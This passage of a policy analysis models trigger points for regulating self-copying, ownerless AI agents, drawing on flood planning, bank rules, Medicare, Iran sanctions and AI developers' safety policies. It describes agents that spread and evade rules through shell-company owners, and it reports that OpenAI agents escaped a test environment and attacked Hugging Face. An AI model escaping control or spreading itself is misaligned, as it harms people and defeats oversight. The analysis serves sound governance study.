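With x_min at 1%, the right-hand side is 3.2, so a six-year lead time works for any s up to about 0.53, and a six-month lead time for any s up to 6.4. Making detectors ten times as sensitive, so that they could measure 0.1%, would raise the right-hand side to 5.5 and both limits by about 70%. Cutting the lead time from six years to six months raises the limit twelvefold, so planners with money for only one of these should usually spend it on shortening the lead time.

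Governments can do most of the six years' work in advance. The legislature can pass the licensing law now, with a clause that brings it into force when the share reaches the trigger point, and officials can build the licensing system. After the signal, confirming it would take perhaps four months and switching the system on another two. For an s of 2, this raises the necessary trigger point from 1.5 parts per million to about 8%, which an auditor could find with a few dozen samples.

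Authorising an action beforehand has drawbacks too. The legislature has to debate a rule before anyone knows whether the country will need it, and a government may be tempted to use the power for something else. A law that takes effect automatically also depends heavily on one measurement, so whoever controls that measurement controls whether the law takes effect.

These triggers also assume that the action works as soon as it takes effect, which is optimistic. In the sample plan, Stage C lowers s by 1.5. If s is 2, the share still grows at 0.5 after the suspension, so if the suspension took effect at 20%, the share would immediately pass that limit. To keep the share below 20% for another five years, the suspension would have to take effect at about 2%. Even with a six-month lead time, the trigger would then have to be 0.75%.

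### False alarms

A low trigger gives a government more time to act but raises more false alarms. Suppose a dangerous spread begins in 1% of years, and the signpost detects 90% of these cases but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Over 10,000 years, it would raise 90 alarms in the 100 years with a real case and 495 in the 9,900 years without one. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be real. If a government suspended agents after every alarm, the industry and the voters would probably stop believing it after two or three mistakes.

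If the government waited until two independent signposts agreed, it would get an alarm in 81 of the 100 real cases and in only about 25 of the quiet years, so 77% of the alarms would be real. But it would miss 19% of the real cases instead of 10%.

The difference is larger for a government that watches many industries, like the one in the delivery example. With one signpost for each of fifty industries, it would get two or three false alarms every year. With two for each, both of which must be met, it would get one about every eight years. Requiring two signposts is the best available answer to the worry that early triggers would burden industries where nothing was going to happen.

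The benefit of requiring two signposts to agree depends heavily on their being independent. If a false alarm from one came with a 40% chance of a false alarm from the other, perhaps because both used data from the same cloud companies, only 29% of the joint alarms would be real. Waiting for agreement also takes time. If s is 2 and the second signpost lags the first by a year, the share rises from 1% to about 7% in that year.

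Costlier actions should require stronger evidence. If an action would fully prevent the harm, taking it after a single alarm is worthwhile only when it costs less than about 15% of that harm. After a joint alarm, the limit rises to 77%. One signpost could therefore trigger low-cost steps, such as more audits and a rehearsal with the cloud companies, while licences and suspensions would require two.

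Dutch planners grade their signals in a similar way. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest calling a trend strong if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, moderate between 5% and 15%, and weak up to 25%. A weak signal is enough to justify research and preparation. Flood defences normally need a strong signal because they cost so much. But if they take 20 or 30 years to build and the danger is great, a government might start building after only a weak signal, provided projections support it. Sometimes even that is too late, and the government has to decide before any signal appears.

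Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time*, work through this trade-off for the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre dam that separates Lake IJssel from the Wadden Sea. For every possible trigger value, they calculate the chance of "regretful action" (acting when conditions have not changed) and of "missed adaptation" (failing to act when the dam no longer protects well enough).

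The researchers first tried the rate of sea-level rise, averaged over ten years. With it they could detect a faster-rising sea with very little error but could hardly detect stronger storms, which would endanger the dam just as much. With the yearly highest water level, averaged over twenty years, they could detect both. A trigger between 2.3 and 2.6 metres gave the lowest total cost, counting the money spent on needless work and the damage from work that came too late.

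The planners also wanted to know if the dam was becoming safer than it needed to be, in which case the government could remove part of it and make room for nature. The same signpost was poor at detecting this, and no trigger value kept both kinds of error low. Adding readings from four neighbouring stations helped, but a real risk of error remained.

Part of the reason is that the safer condition lay closer to the starting point. The dam has to withstand a flood expected once in 10,000 years. The danger signal represented a dam that would fail once in 5,000 years, and the safety signal one that would fail once in 12,000. A plan for AI would have the same trouble with loosening restrictions. A change from moderate to small risk from AI agents is slight, and the evidence for it will be weaker than the evidence for a dangerous surge.

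When no trigger value keeps both errors low, Raso and colleagues advise planners to find better signposts or, if they can't, to fall back on a fixed measure that works in all the futures they consider. They add that the choice of trigger is partly political. A needless suspension would harm cloud companies and their customers, while a missed one would harm the whole public, so the two groups will want different trigger values.

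### Where the formula breaks down

The formula treats s as known, but regulators have to estimate it from a few early readings. Suppose they inspect 10,000 randomly chosen servers each year and find ownerless agents on 10 of them in the first year and 16 in the second. The best estimate of s is 0.47, which puts the tipping point about eleven years away. But the counts are so small that a 95% confidence interval for s runs from about −0.3 to 1.3, so the share could be shrinking, or the tipping point could be four years away. If they inspected a million servers and found the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.39 to 0.55, putting the tipping point 9 to 13 years away. Paying for large samples early therefore gives a government a precise estimate several years sooner.

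Malaria researchers had the same problem when they simulated the spread of drug-resistant parasites. In *Incorporating genetic selection into individual-based models of malaria and other infectious diseases*, estimates of s were right on average for any observation period, but they varied less over longer periods. The researchers settled on 720 days. If s is 2, 720 days is longer than the warning time from a 1% trigger.

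Fast selection is easier to see, which offsets some of this. If s were 2, the 10 servers of the first year would become about 74 in the second, too large a rise to mistake for noise. A set of 2,601 simulations in *Quantifying the predictability of evolution by analysis of coalescent rate variation* showed the same pattern in family trees of genes. Even a very small advantage was detectable with many samples of the variant, and a rare variant was detectable if its advantage was large. Confirming a signal should therefore take less time when the danger is moving quickly, but it will still take some, because finding a new variant does not establish that it is a threat. Health authorities also have to track changes in its prevalence reliably over short periods, according to *SARS-CoV-2 diagnostic testing rates determine the sensitivity of genomic surveillance programs*.

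A share may also rise for reasons other than selection. *Estimating the strength of selection for new SARS-CoV-2 variants* accounts for variants that become common because infected travellers keep bringing them in, and uses data from several countries to estimate a variant's real advantage. The AI equivalent might be a foreign company going bankrupt, so that all its agents lose their owner on the same day. The share would jump once and then stay roughly level, but a regulator who fitted the curve to the two readings would predict a disaster. Readings from several countries would help here too.

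The assumption that s stays constant is the most doubtful part of the formula. Suppose s is 0.5 when the share reaches 1% and then rises by 0.25 a year because each generation of agents is better at finding machines to run on. The share then reaches 20% after 3.4 years instead of 6.4. If s instead stays at 0.5 for two years and then jumps to 2, the share reaches 20% after 3.1 years. A change in pace is plausible, given METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. But s may also fall once agents have taken over the machines that are easiest to reach.

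A jump is worse for monitoring because no earlier reading would reveal it. Haasnoot and colleagues say that abrupt changes are less likely to give a signal. Regulators can protect themselves by calculating the warning time using a higher s than they have measured. If they measure 0.5 but plan for 1, a six-year lead time needs a trigger of about 0.06% instead of 1.2%. The share in the sample plan is already above 0.06%, so regulators who plan for 1 would need to act now.

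Regulators could also base the trigger on the time remaining instead of a fixed share. Each year they would estimate how long the share will take to reach 20%, using the upper end of the confidence interval for s, and act when that time falls to the lead time plus a margin. This trigger would go off when the share was above 10% in the slow future and at a fraction of a percent in a fast one. It is harder to explain than a fixed 1% trigger and easier to dispute, and a company could use up months of the lead time arguing about the confidence interval.

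Any trigger also depends on what the planners believed when they set it. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2016) call this the "shadow of the past" in *On the role of model-based monitoring for adaptive planning under uncertainty*. They argue that a monitoring system that never changes suffers from the same uncertainties that the adaptive plan was meant to handle, and that planners often overlook how much they will learn. They suggest borrowing from control engineering, where a controller uses every new observation to update its model of the machine. For the sample plan, this would mean revising the estimates of s, the lead time and the 20% limit itself every year.

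Finally, the formula doesn't account for irreversible steps. It counts the years until the ownerless share reaches 20%, as if everything before that point could be undone. But a developer could publish a self-copying model when the share was 0.1%, and later readings would then matter little.

### What can wait and what cannot

Regulators can wait for a trigger before starting a commitment if they could complete it within the warning time at the fastest growth they consider plausible, and if a late start would do no permanent harm. This test extends the warning-time tree by quantifying whether the warning will come early enough. For the sample plan, with an s of up to about 2, the test gives the following order.

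| Commitment | When to make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Registry, signed identities and tracing in new data centres | Now | They take about four years, and every later trigger depends on their readings |
| Legal power to suspend copying | Now | The law takes two years, and the order then takes days |
| Licence rules and a tested licensing system | Build now, apply later | Building takes years, and switching on takes months |
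| Ban on publishing self-copying models | Now | Nobody can recall a published model |
| Licences and caps in force | At the trigger, on two signposts | Costly if needless, and a government can repeal them |
| Suspension of copying | At the trigger, on two signposts | Quick to order and mostly reversible |

The ban is the hardest entry to defend, because it restricts people now against a danger that may never come. It is also the only entry where waiting for evidence could mean getting it too late to use. Even Boudry supports a ban of this kind, and a sunset clause would limit how long it restricted people if the danger never came.

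We can see how much this order gains over simpler policies by comparing three governments that each start with an ownerless share of 0.1%. The first waits until the share reaches 1% before starting work on rules, which takes the full six-year lead time. The second follows the table. The third suspends all unlicensed copying in year four, as soon as the law and the tracing allow, and never lifts the suspension.

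| Policy | No selection (s = 0) | Slow selection (s = 0.1) | Fast selection (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then prepare | Spends almost nothing | Rules arrive in year 29, at a share of 2% | Rules arrive in year 8, at a share of 80% |
| Prepare now, impose at 1% | Pays for a registry and for powers it never uses | Licences arrive in year 24, at a share of 1% | Suspension in year 4 or 5, at a share of 8% |
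| Suspend as soon as possible | Blocks useful software for nothing | Suspends copying half a century before the tipping point | Suspension in year 4, at a share of 5% |

The staged plan is the only one of the three that avoids a very bad result in every column, which is the reason to choose it when nobody knows which column matches reality. It is never the best in any column. Without selection, the government that waited has spent less, and with fast selection, the strict government acts slightly earlier.

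The comparison makes the first government look better than it should, because it assumes that a state without a registry would notice when the share reached 1%, which it very likely would not. The second government comes close to failure in the fast column. Its signed identities start working in year four, when the share is already 5%, well past the trigger, so its first reliable reading sets off the emergency measure. If the scheme took two years longer, the share would be 29% before anyone could trace it.

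If selection is absent, the first two governments learn that the danger was imaginary, because the share stays at 0.1% without any restriction. The third can't tell unless it lifts the order somewhere as a trial.

At an s of 10, all three fail. The share goes from 0.1% to 20% in under seven months, before a legislature could finish debating a response, so a trigger helps only if the powers, the tracing and the staff to use them are already in place. Even then, regulators have only weeks to confirm what they see. Because the formula depends only on the product of s and the lead time, a shaping action that cut s from 10 to 2, perhaps by closing security holes, would help as much as cutting the government's lead time to a fifth, and it would not have to wait for a signal.

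## How preset triggers have worked in other fields

The calculations so far assume that a government acts once a signpost reaches its trigger point. Governments have made similar promises before, about failing banks, doctors' fees and nuclear enrichment, but have not always kept them.

### Capital thresholds for American banks

In the 1980s, American bank supervisors could often see which banks were in trouble but delayed acting. In *Bank Supervision* (1991), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of the 72 cases it examined. Later that year, Congress took away much of the regulators' discretion.

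Under the new rules, called prompt corrective action, the trigger is the level of a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before they reach depositors. Regulators use several ratios to sort banks into five categories. The broadest ratio compares capital with assets weighted by risk, and it must be at least 10% for a bank to count as well capitalised. Below 8% the bank is undercapitalised and must submit a plan to rebuild its capital, and below 6% it faces stricter measures. When its tangible equity, the most solid part of its capital, falls to 2% of total assets, regulators generally have to close it within 90 days.

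Few banks failed in the next fifteen years, so the rules had no serious test until the financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) follows the 569 banks that became undercapitalised between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, 223 were still in trouble, 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, and 30 had recovered. Another 25 banks failed without first crossing a threshold.

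All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that had never set off the trigger. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund, told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. This probably kept some banks from failing, a benefit that the comparison misses because it covers only banks that failed.

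The trigger came late because capital is one of the last things to fall, after borrowers have stopped paying and the bank has recorded its losses. GAO found that regulators had put 82.5% of 252 failed banks on a watch list in the two years before they failed. The median time from watch list to failure was 631 days, but regulators often made little use of it. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until the last 180 days. Regulators got quicker with practice, and the proportion fell to about 22% for later failures.

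Bad loans could have served as an earlier signpost. GAO found that in 2006 the share of bad loans at banks that would later fail began to pull away from the share at healthy banks. A one-standard-deviation rise in bad loans raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%.

The inspectors general of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve (2011) compared the mandatory and voluntary parts of the law in *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation*. They found that regulators had carried out the mandatory part, promptly closing the 117 banks that had reached the last category. One quarter before failure, the median failed bank still had equity worth 1.76% of its assets, compared with −1.03% for 1980 to 1994.

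Losses were still higher than in the earlier crisis, at an estimated 25% of assets compared with 21%. One reason was that the banks' own accounts were much too optimistic. When the FDIC commissioned valuations of 190 failed banks, the median bank's assets were worth 36% less than its books showed. The valuations were for an immediate sale in a bad market, so they overstate the error, but a bank that reports 2% equity is already insolvent if it has overvalued its assets by even a tenth.

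The voluntary part of the law lets regulators act against risky practices while a bank still looks healthy. Between January 2006 and March 2010, the regulator of national banks used it on 21 institutions, and the FDIC used it twice. Regulators told the inspectors general that their other tools were as good and often faster, but they also tended to use those tools only after a bank's finances had worsened. Examiners had described the problem in the 1980s, when they found it hard to persuade anyone that a profitable bank was in danger. The regulators in the delivery example would face the same difficulty, since the firms without dispatchers are the ones making money.

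Bank supervisors were still slow to escalate concerns after the reforms that followed the crisis. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) again called on the Federal Reserve and the FDIC to fix the way they escalate concerns.

### A payment formula that Congress kept suspending

The 1997 formula for doctors' fees under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, was more automatic than the bank rules. Each year it compared what Medicare spent on doctors with a target tied to national income. If spending stayed within the target, fees rose roughly in line with doctors' costs. If spending went over, the formula cut fees by up to 7% a year in the following years until the excess was recovered.

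Medicare's Sustainable Growth Rate formula cut physician fees by 4.8% in 2002, when spending first exceeded the target, but it never cut them again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015), Congress passed 17 laws between 2003 and April 2014 to override the cuts. The longest override lasted two years and the shortest a month. Three times in 2010, Congress let one override run out before it had passed the next. Medicare has to wait two weeks before paying an electronic claim, and that delay covered the first two gaps. The third lasted so long that Congress had to make the new law retroactive.

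Postponing a cut made the next one larger, because the excess spending kept accumulating. From late 2006, each override also required Medicare to calculate the following year's fees as if the override had never happened. Five successive annual cuts of 5%, all postponed, would therefore become a single cut of 23%. The cut scheduled for January 2012 was 27.4%. Few legislators would let doctors' fees fall by a quarter overnight, so the threat became less credible as the cut grew.

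Abolishing the formula looked expensive because budget forecasters have to assume that current law will take effect, so they counted its future cuts as savings. In July 2012 they estimated that freezing fees for ten years would cost $273 billion. By February 2013 the estimate had halved, largely because spending on doctors had slowed, which made repeal easier. *Medicare legislation repeals flawed physician payment formula, avoids cuts* (Backer, 2015) reports that the Senate voted for repeal by 92 to 8 in April 2015, just in time to prevent a 21.2% cut.

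The formula may still have limited fee increases. Under the overrides, fees rose by between 0% and 2.2% at a time, and doctors might have won larger increases if Congress had not been able to present a freeze as relief from a scheduled cut. But the formula failed as a trigger after one use, because Congress had written it and could cancel it by passing an ordinary law, and every year it had a good reason to.

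### The return of sanctions on Iran

In the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran. The negotiators expected that the Council might disagree about whether Iran was complying, so they made the return of sanctions the default. Any state in the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. Sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted.

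Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, which normally lets them protect a country from sanctions. Under this procedure, known as snapback, a veto could only stop the sanctions relief from continuing. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* explains that nobody could block snapback. The resolution containing the procedure also had an end date, 18 October 2025, when the Council would stop considering the issue and the trigger would expire.

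The United States left the agreement in 2018. According to France, Germany and Britain, Iran had exceeded all the limits on its nuclear programme since 2019 (German Federal Foreign Office, *E3 joint statement on Iran*, 2025). The three governments opened the agreement's dispute procedure in January 2020 and spent years negotiating. In July 2025 they offered to extend the deadline for using snapback if Iran resumed talks and cooperated with inspectors. They used snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it expired. By then Iran held 48 times as much enriched uranium as the agreement allowed.

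The governments took about six years to use a trigger that then took 30 days to work. On 19 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, only four of the fifteen members voted to continue sanctions relief for Iran, and nine voted against. Another attempt to extend the relief later that month also failed. The United Nations Secretariat treats the sanctions as back in force since 27 September.

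Enforcing the restored sanctions has gone much worse. Russia and China say that the three governments had no right to use snapback and that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025. The dispute has hindered the committee that oversees the sanctions, which held no meetings in its first nine months, according to *Iran* (2026) by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. The committee did deal with 13 requests for exemptions from asset freezes, but Russia and China apparently blocked the eight experts proposed for its monitoring panel. In September 2026 the two countries vetoed a renewal of the panel's mandate that 11 members had voted for, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The United States now wants to set up a monitoring body outside the Council, according to The National's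 *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

Information about Iran's nuclear programme has got worse too. Iran had restricted inspectors for years, and by July 2026 the UN's nuclear agency said it could no longer fully monitor the programme. Israel fought a war with Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined Israel in new strikes in February 2026. As a result, nobody can separate the effect of the sanctions from the effect of the fighting.

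### Monitoring without an agreed point for action

Conservation biologists have sometimes monitored a species carefully without setting a trigger for action. The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a tiny bat that lived only on an Australian island in the Indian Ocean. *Acting Fast Helps Avoid Extinction* (Martin et al., 2012) describes how scientists recorded its decline from the 1990s while officials put off a decision. By early 2009 perhaps 20 bats remained. In July the government approved an attempt to catch some for captive breeding. The team that went to the island in August found one bat, failed to catch it, and last heard it on 26 August.

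*Counting the Books While the Library Burns* (Lindenmayer, Piggott and Wintle, 2013) collects similar cases and argues that a monitoring programme should specify beforehand which finding will start which action and what that action will cost. A trigger might not have saved the pipistrelle, because nobody knew for certain what was killing it, but captive breeding would have been attempted while more than one bat was left.

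Flood planners have more time, so they can manage with less binding arrangements. The signal that moved the Thames Barrier deadline was more about the Environment Agency's own lead time than about the sea. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for roads and waterways, has run a general early-warning system since 2010. Twice a year, staff collect and interpret weak signals and present them to the board, which decides what to do. No signal obliges the board to act. *Anticipating surprise* (Van Der Steen, Scherpenisse and Van Twist, 2018), a study of the system, warns that organisations tend to interpret new signals through old habits. A board that can always wait another six months is under little pressure to change those habits.

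### Choices for whoever writes a trigger

An automatic trigger helps officials act when they are under pressure to wait. Regulators told GAO that the 90-day rule gives state officials the authority to close a bank despite heavy pressure to give it more time. Regulators seldom used the powers that the same law left to their discretion. But an automatic rule takes effect only when a preset number is reached, and 25 banks failed without reaching it. Such a rule can also be so harsh that legislators cancel it, as they did with the Medicare cuts.

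Under the banking law, a regulator may keep a bank open past the 90 days only if the FDIC agrees and both put in writing why another course would cost the insurance fund less. The sample plan could use a similar compromise, with licences coming into force at the trigger point unless two agencies publish their reasons for waiting. A legislature could still repeal the law behind the plan. The best protection against repeal is probably a first step so mild that legislators wouldn't think it worth voting to stop.

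Someone also has to certify that the reading has reached the trigger. The monitored party is the easiest choice because it already has the data, but its figures can be late and too favorable, as the failed banks' accounts were. Snapback gave this power to any single participant, and Britain's representative told the Council that the procedure required only a notification. No one could block the trigger, but Russia and China could easily reject the result because they had not agreed to any finding. Countries also disputed who counted as a participant. In a letter circulated by the UN Security Council (2020), the United States argued that it could still use snapback after leaving the agreement. Most other members rejected the claim, and the sanctions stayed lifted for five more years.

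An independent certifier, such as the UN's nuclear agency, has more authority than either, but it needs access, which the monitored party can withdraw. A trigger could therefore also activate when data stops arriving. For example, if a cloud company stopped reporting for three months, regulators would assume that its share of ownerless agents had passed the trigger point. This removes the incentive to hide data. It would also punish a company whose reporting system had broken, so the company would need a short period to repair it and a right of appeal.

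Snapback was fast largely because powers and money had been granted beforehand. The Council did not have to draft anything, because six old resolutions came back into force as written. But the committee and the expert panel had lapsed after 2015, and reviving them required new agreement on chairs and experts, which Russia and China refused. A government writing a trigger for AI could avoid this by appointing the inspectors when it passes the law and paying them even in years when the trigger isn't met.

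The objection is that idle institutions cost money and lose their skills. No American bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007, and state regulators had so few closures after the 1980s that FDIC officials valued the law partly as a written guide for people who had never closed a bank. Rehearsals would help preserve those skills. Money can also run short. The deposit insurance fund fell from $50.7 billion at the start of 2007 to minus $20.8 billion at the end of 2009. The FDIC kept closing banks, with 157 failures in 2010, but a smaller agency with no money left might have delayed.

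A trigger can make a rule easier to tighten than to loosen. Under snapback, one complaint was enough to end the sanctions relief, and keeping it would have taken nine votes and no veto. This asymmetry suits dangers that are hard to reverse, and it makes a promise of restraint more believable. But a mistaken tightening can last a long time. Any permanent member can now veto a resolution to lift the restored sanctions, even if Iran meets every demand. Parties who foresee this may refuse to sign. In the sample plan, the asymmetry makes more sense for licences, which firms can operate under, than for a suspension of all unlicensed copying.

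The Iran resolution also provided that a complaint would automatically bring the sanctions back and that the passing of ten years would automatically end the whole matter. The sanctions returned three weeks before the end date. Iran still argues that the date ended everything, most recently in a letter of 2 December 2026, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*. The European governments answer that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions expired. A policy that combines triggers with expiry dates should state which one prevails when both apply.

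A trigger is also more likely to hold if the people it hurts have some reason to accept it. The Medicare cuts fell on doctors, who could tell any legislator what a 20% cut would do to their patients. The savings would have been spread thinly among taxpayers and among patients, whose premiums cover about a quarter of the cost of that part of Medicare. The sanctions hurt Iran badly but most Council members very little, so nine members could vote for their return without much trouble at home. A suspension of AI agents would be more like the Medicare case, because cloud companies and their customers would lose money immediately, while the public would gain protection from something that had not happened yet.

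Compensation could reduce the resistance. Banks pay deposit insurance premiums that rise with the risks they take, and owners of self-copying agents could pay into a similar fund, with higher fees for agents that are harder to switch off. The fund would compensate customers who lost a service during a suspension. But no one would pay fees for agents without owners, so the firms that obeyed the rules would cover the damage done by those that didn't. Compensation would also make it safer for customers to depend on the riskier agents. Smaller, more frequent steps are an alternative if the agents spread slowly enough.

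### How far these cases carry over

The bank rules, the Medicare formula and the pipistrelle case each involved one government that could act alone if it chose. A plan for AI would need several states with computing capacity to act together, so the Iran agreement, which involved many states, is the closer precedent. It is a discouraging one because the trigger worked but enforcement broke down.

The record also consists largely of famous cases, and triggers that work without incident attract fewer official inquiries. In the bank case, auditors studied failed banks much more closely than banks that raised capital in time.

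The more serious difference is how fast the monitored party can adapt. Banks adapted to the thresholds partly as regulators wanted, by holding more capital, and partly by being slow to admit losses. Iran adapted over years by restricting inspectors. Self-copying agents could adapt between one reading and the next, and a trigger would favor the ones that did. If the plan counts only agents without an accountable owner, agents that can acquire a nominal owner, such as a shell company, escape the rules and keep spreading while the others stop. Regulators would have to keep revising the definition, which is an argument against writing it into a statute that only the legislature can change.

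We can put the delays from these cases directly into the formula for the ownerless share. The table shows what the share would be at the end of each delay if it started at 1% and nothing slowed the agents in the meantime.

| Delay | Length | Share afterwards if s = 0.5 | Share afterwards if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From complaint to sanctions on Iran | 30 days | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Deadline for closing a critically undercapitalised bank | 90 days | 1.1% | 1.6% |
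| From watch list to bank failure (median) | 631 days | 2.3% | 24% |
| From Iran's first breaches to the complaint | About 6 years | 17% | Over 99% |
| From the first Medicare override to repeal | 12 years | 80% | Over 99% |

The two delays with a legal deadline would be harmless at either speed. In the other three, somebody could decide to wait, and at the faster speed each of those delays would let the share pass the 20% tipping point. Institutions have therefore acted within the six months that the sample plan needs for its licences, but only where the law had already set what would happen and by when. Even the 90-day period began with a reading that came too late. A government could copy both deadlines and still fail if it started counting only when the companies' own reports reached 1%.

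## What AI developers did as they neared their own thresholds

AI companies have already tried setting staged commitments for themselves. Starting in 2023, they named abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and most of them promised to stop work on a model if the safeguards weren't ready. By 2026, their best models were close to some of those thresholds, and several of the largest companies had weakened the promise to stop.

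### If-then commitments

METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls them if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards ready, and it will delay the model if it needs more time to build them. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need filters that users cannot easily get around and better protection against theft of the model.

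In an if-then commitment, the ability is the trigger point and the safeguard is the prepared action. The sample plan has no equivalent of the delay, because regulators cannot halt the agents while they prepare a response. A company that stops training keeps its own models from advancing, so the safeguards are ready in time however long they take. The pause is therefore the most valuable part of the commitment, but it is also the part that sets back a company with rivals the most.

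Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended the vagueness of the early policies. Research might take decades to give AI the kind of risk management that older industries have, so he wanted companies to publish rough rules, see what went wrong and improve them, as they do with their products. He suggested that critics worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revised their rules and whether they settled the open questions. This is a good way to learn which safeguards work, but outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company revised a rule because it learned something or because the rule had started to hurt its business.

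By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Most described their thresholds in words, and only xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, relied heavily on benchmark scores. Magic was also the only company to list autonomous replication, the ability closest to the sample plan's concern, by name among its threats.

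Anthropic had once used that ability as a trigger too. Its first policy automatically required stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate and adapt by itself. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a checkpoint that only prompts more testing and faster preparation, because it had decided the abilities it first described were not dangerous enough to justify the safeguards. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also stopped fixing its tests in advance that month, since the best ones changed too quickly, and moved its full assessments from every three months to every six. Each change had a sensible reason and left the company more room to decide whether it had reached a threshold.

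One of these triggers clearly worked. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers, although it could not be sure that its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) reports that the cost was reasonable. By then OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies, and some companies had built similar filters.

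### Anthropic replaces its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version has one list of what the company will do whatever its rivals do and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding measures, such as security good enough to keep hostile states from stealing a model, went on the second list. Anthropic also dropped its promise to stop if risks became unacceptable. In its place, the company publishes nonbinding safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

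Anthropic gave several reasons, including that the thresholds had turned out to be much harder to read than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biology knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before such studies could confirm the signal, which is the first part of any lead time. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for later levels. It cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

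The policy's main argument is that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund add a reason that resembles the trouble with American banks. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could bring costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund also point out that the old pledge had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any rival about to pass one of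 the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strict measures that it could loosen if rivals were careless, but it now starts from milder ones and tightens them if rivals are careful or far behind.

Under the new policy, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The policy doesn't cover the case in which rivals are close behind and careless, where long-run selection would be strongest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the policy doesn't cover, but it has not promised to.

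The rewrite also dropped the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, which was a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It kept the upper one, a dramatic acceleration of progress, so the trigger now comes later. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and again in July. Since July it has applied when the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate reached without much help from AI, and AI research tools are a plausible major cause. It does not apply if AI is only keeping progress steady while other sources of growth slow down. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

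### From June to September

In early June, Anthropic called for the collective trigger that its new policy assumes. Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro proposed a system in which governments and developers would decide together when to slow down. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* quotes them acknowledging that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" because whoever continues could inherit the lead. A few days later, OpenAI raised the idea of an international body that could slow development "if necessary". According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*, the two companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks, and both had just filed to sell shares to the public. The researcher Gary Marcus called the talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing".

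The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, objects that every such call for a pause depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to pause first. None defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge, so the calls had no trigger point in the sense used in flood planning.

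The US Commerce Department acted much faster that month, ordering Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release. It used its existing power over exports and cited national security. The order shows that a state can stop a leading model almost immediately if it already has the legal power.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them had escaped the test environment, and hundreds joined the attack, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI then paused one kind of training, slowed its wider development and stopped work on its next model, Astra. A leading company did pause, but the signal was an attack that had already happened, and the pause was short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

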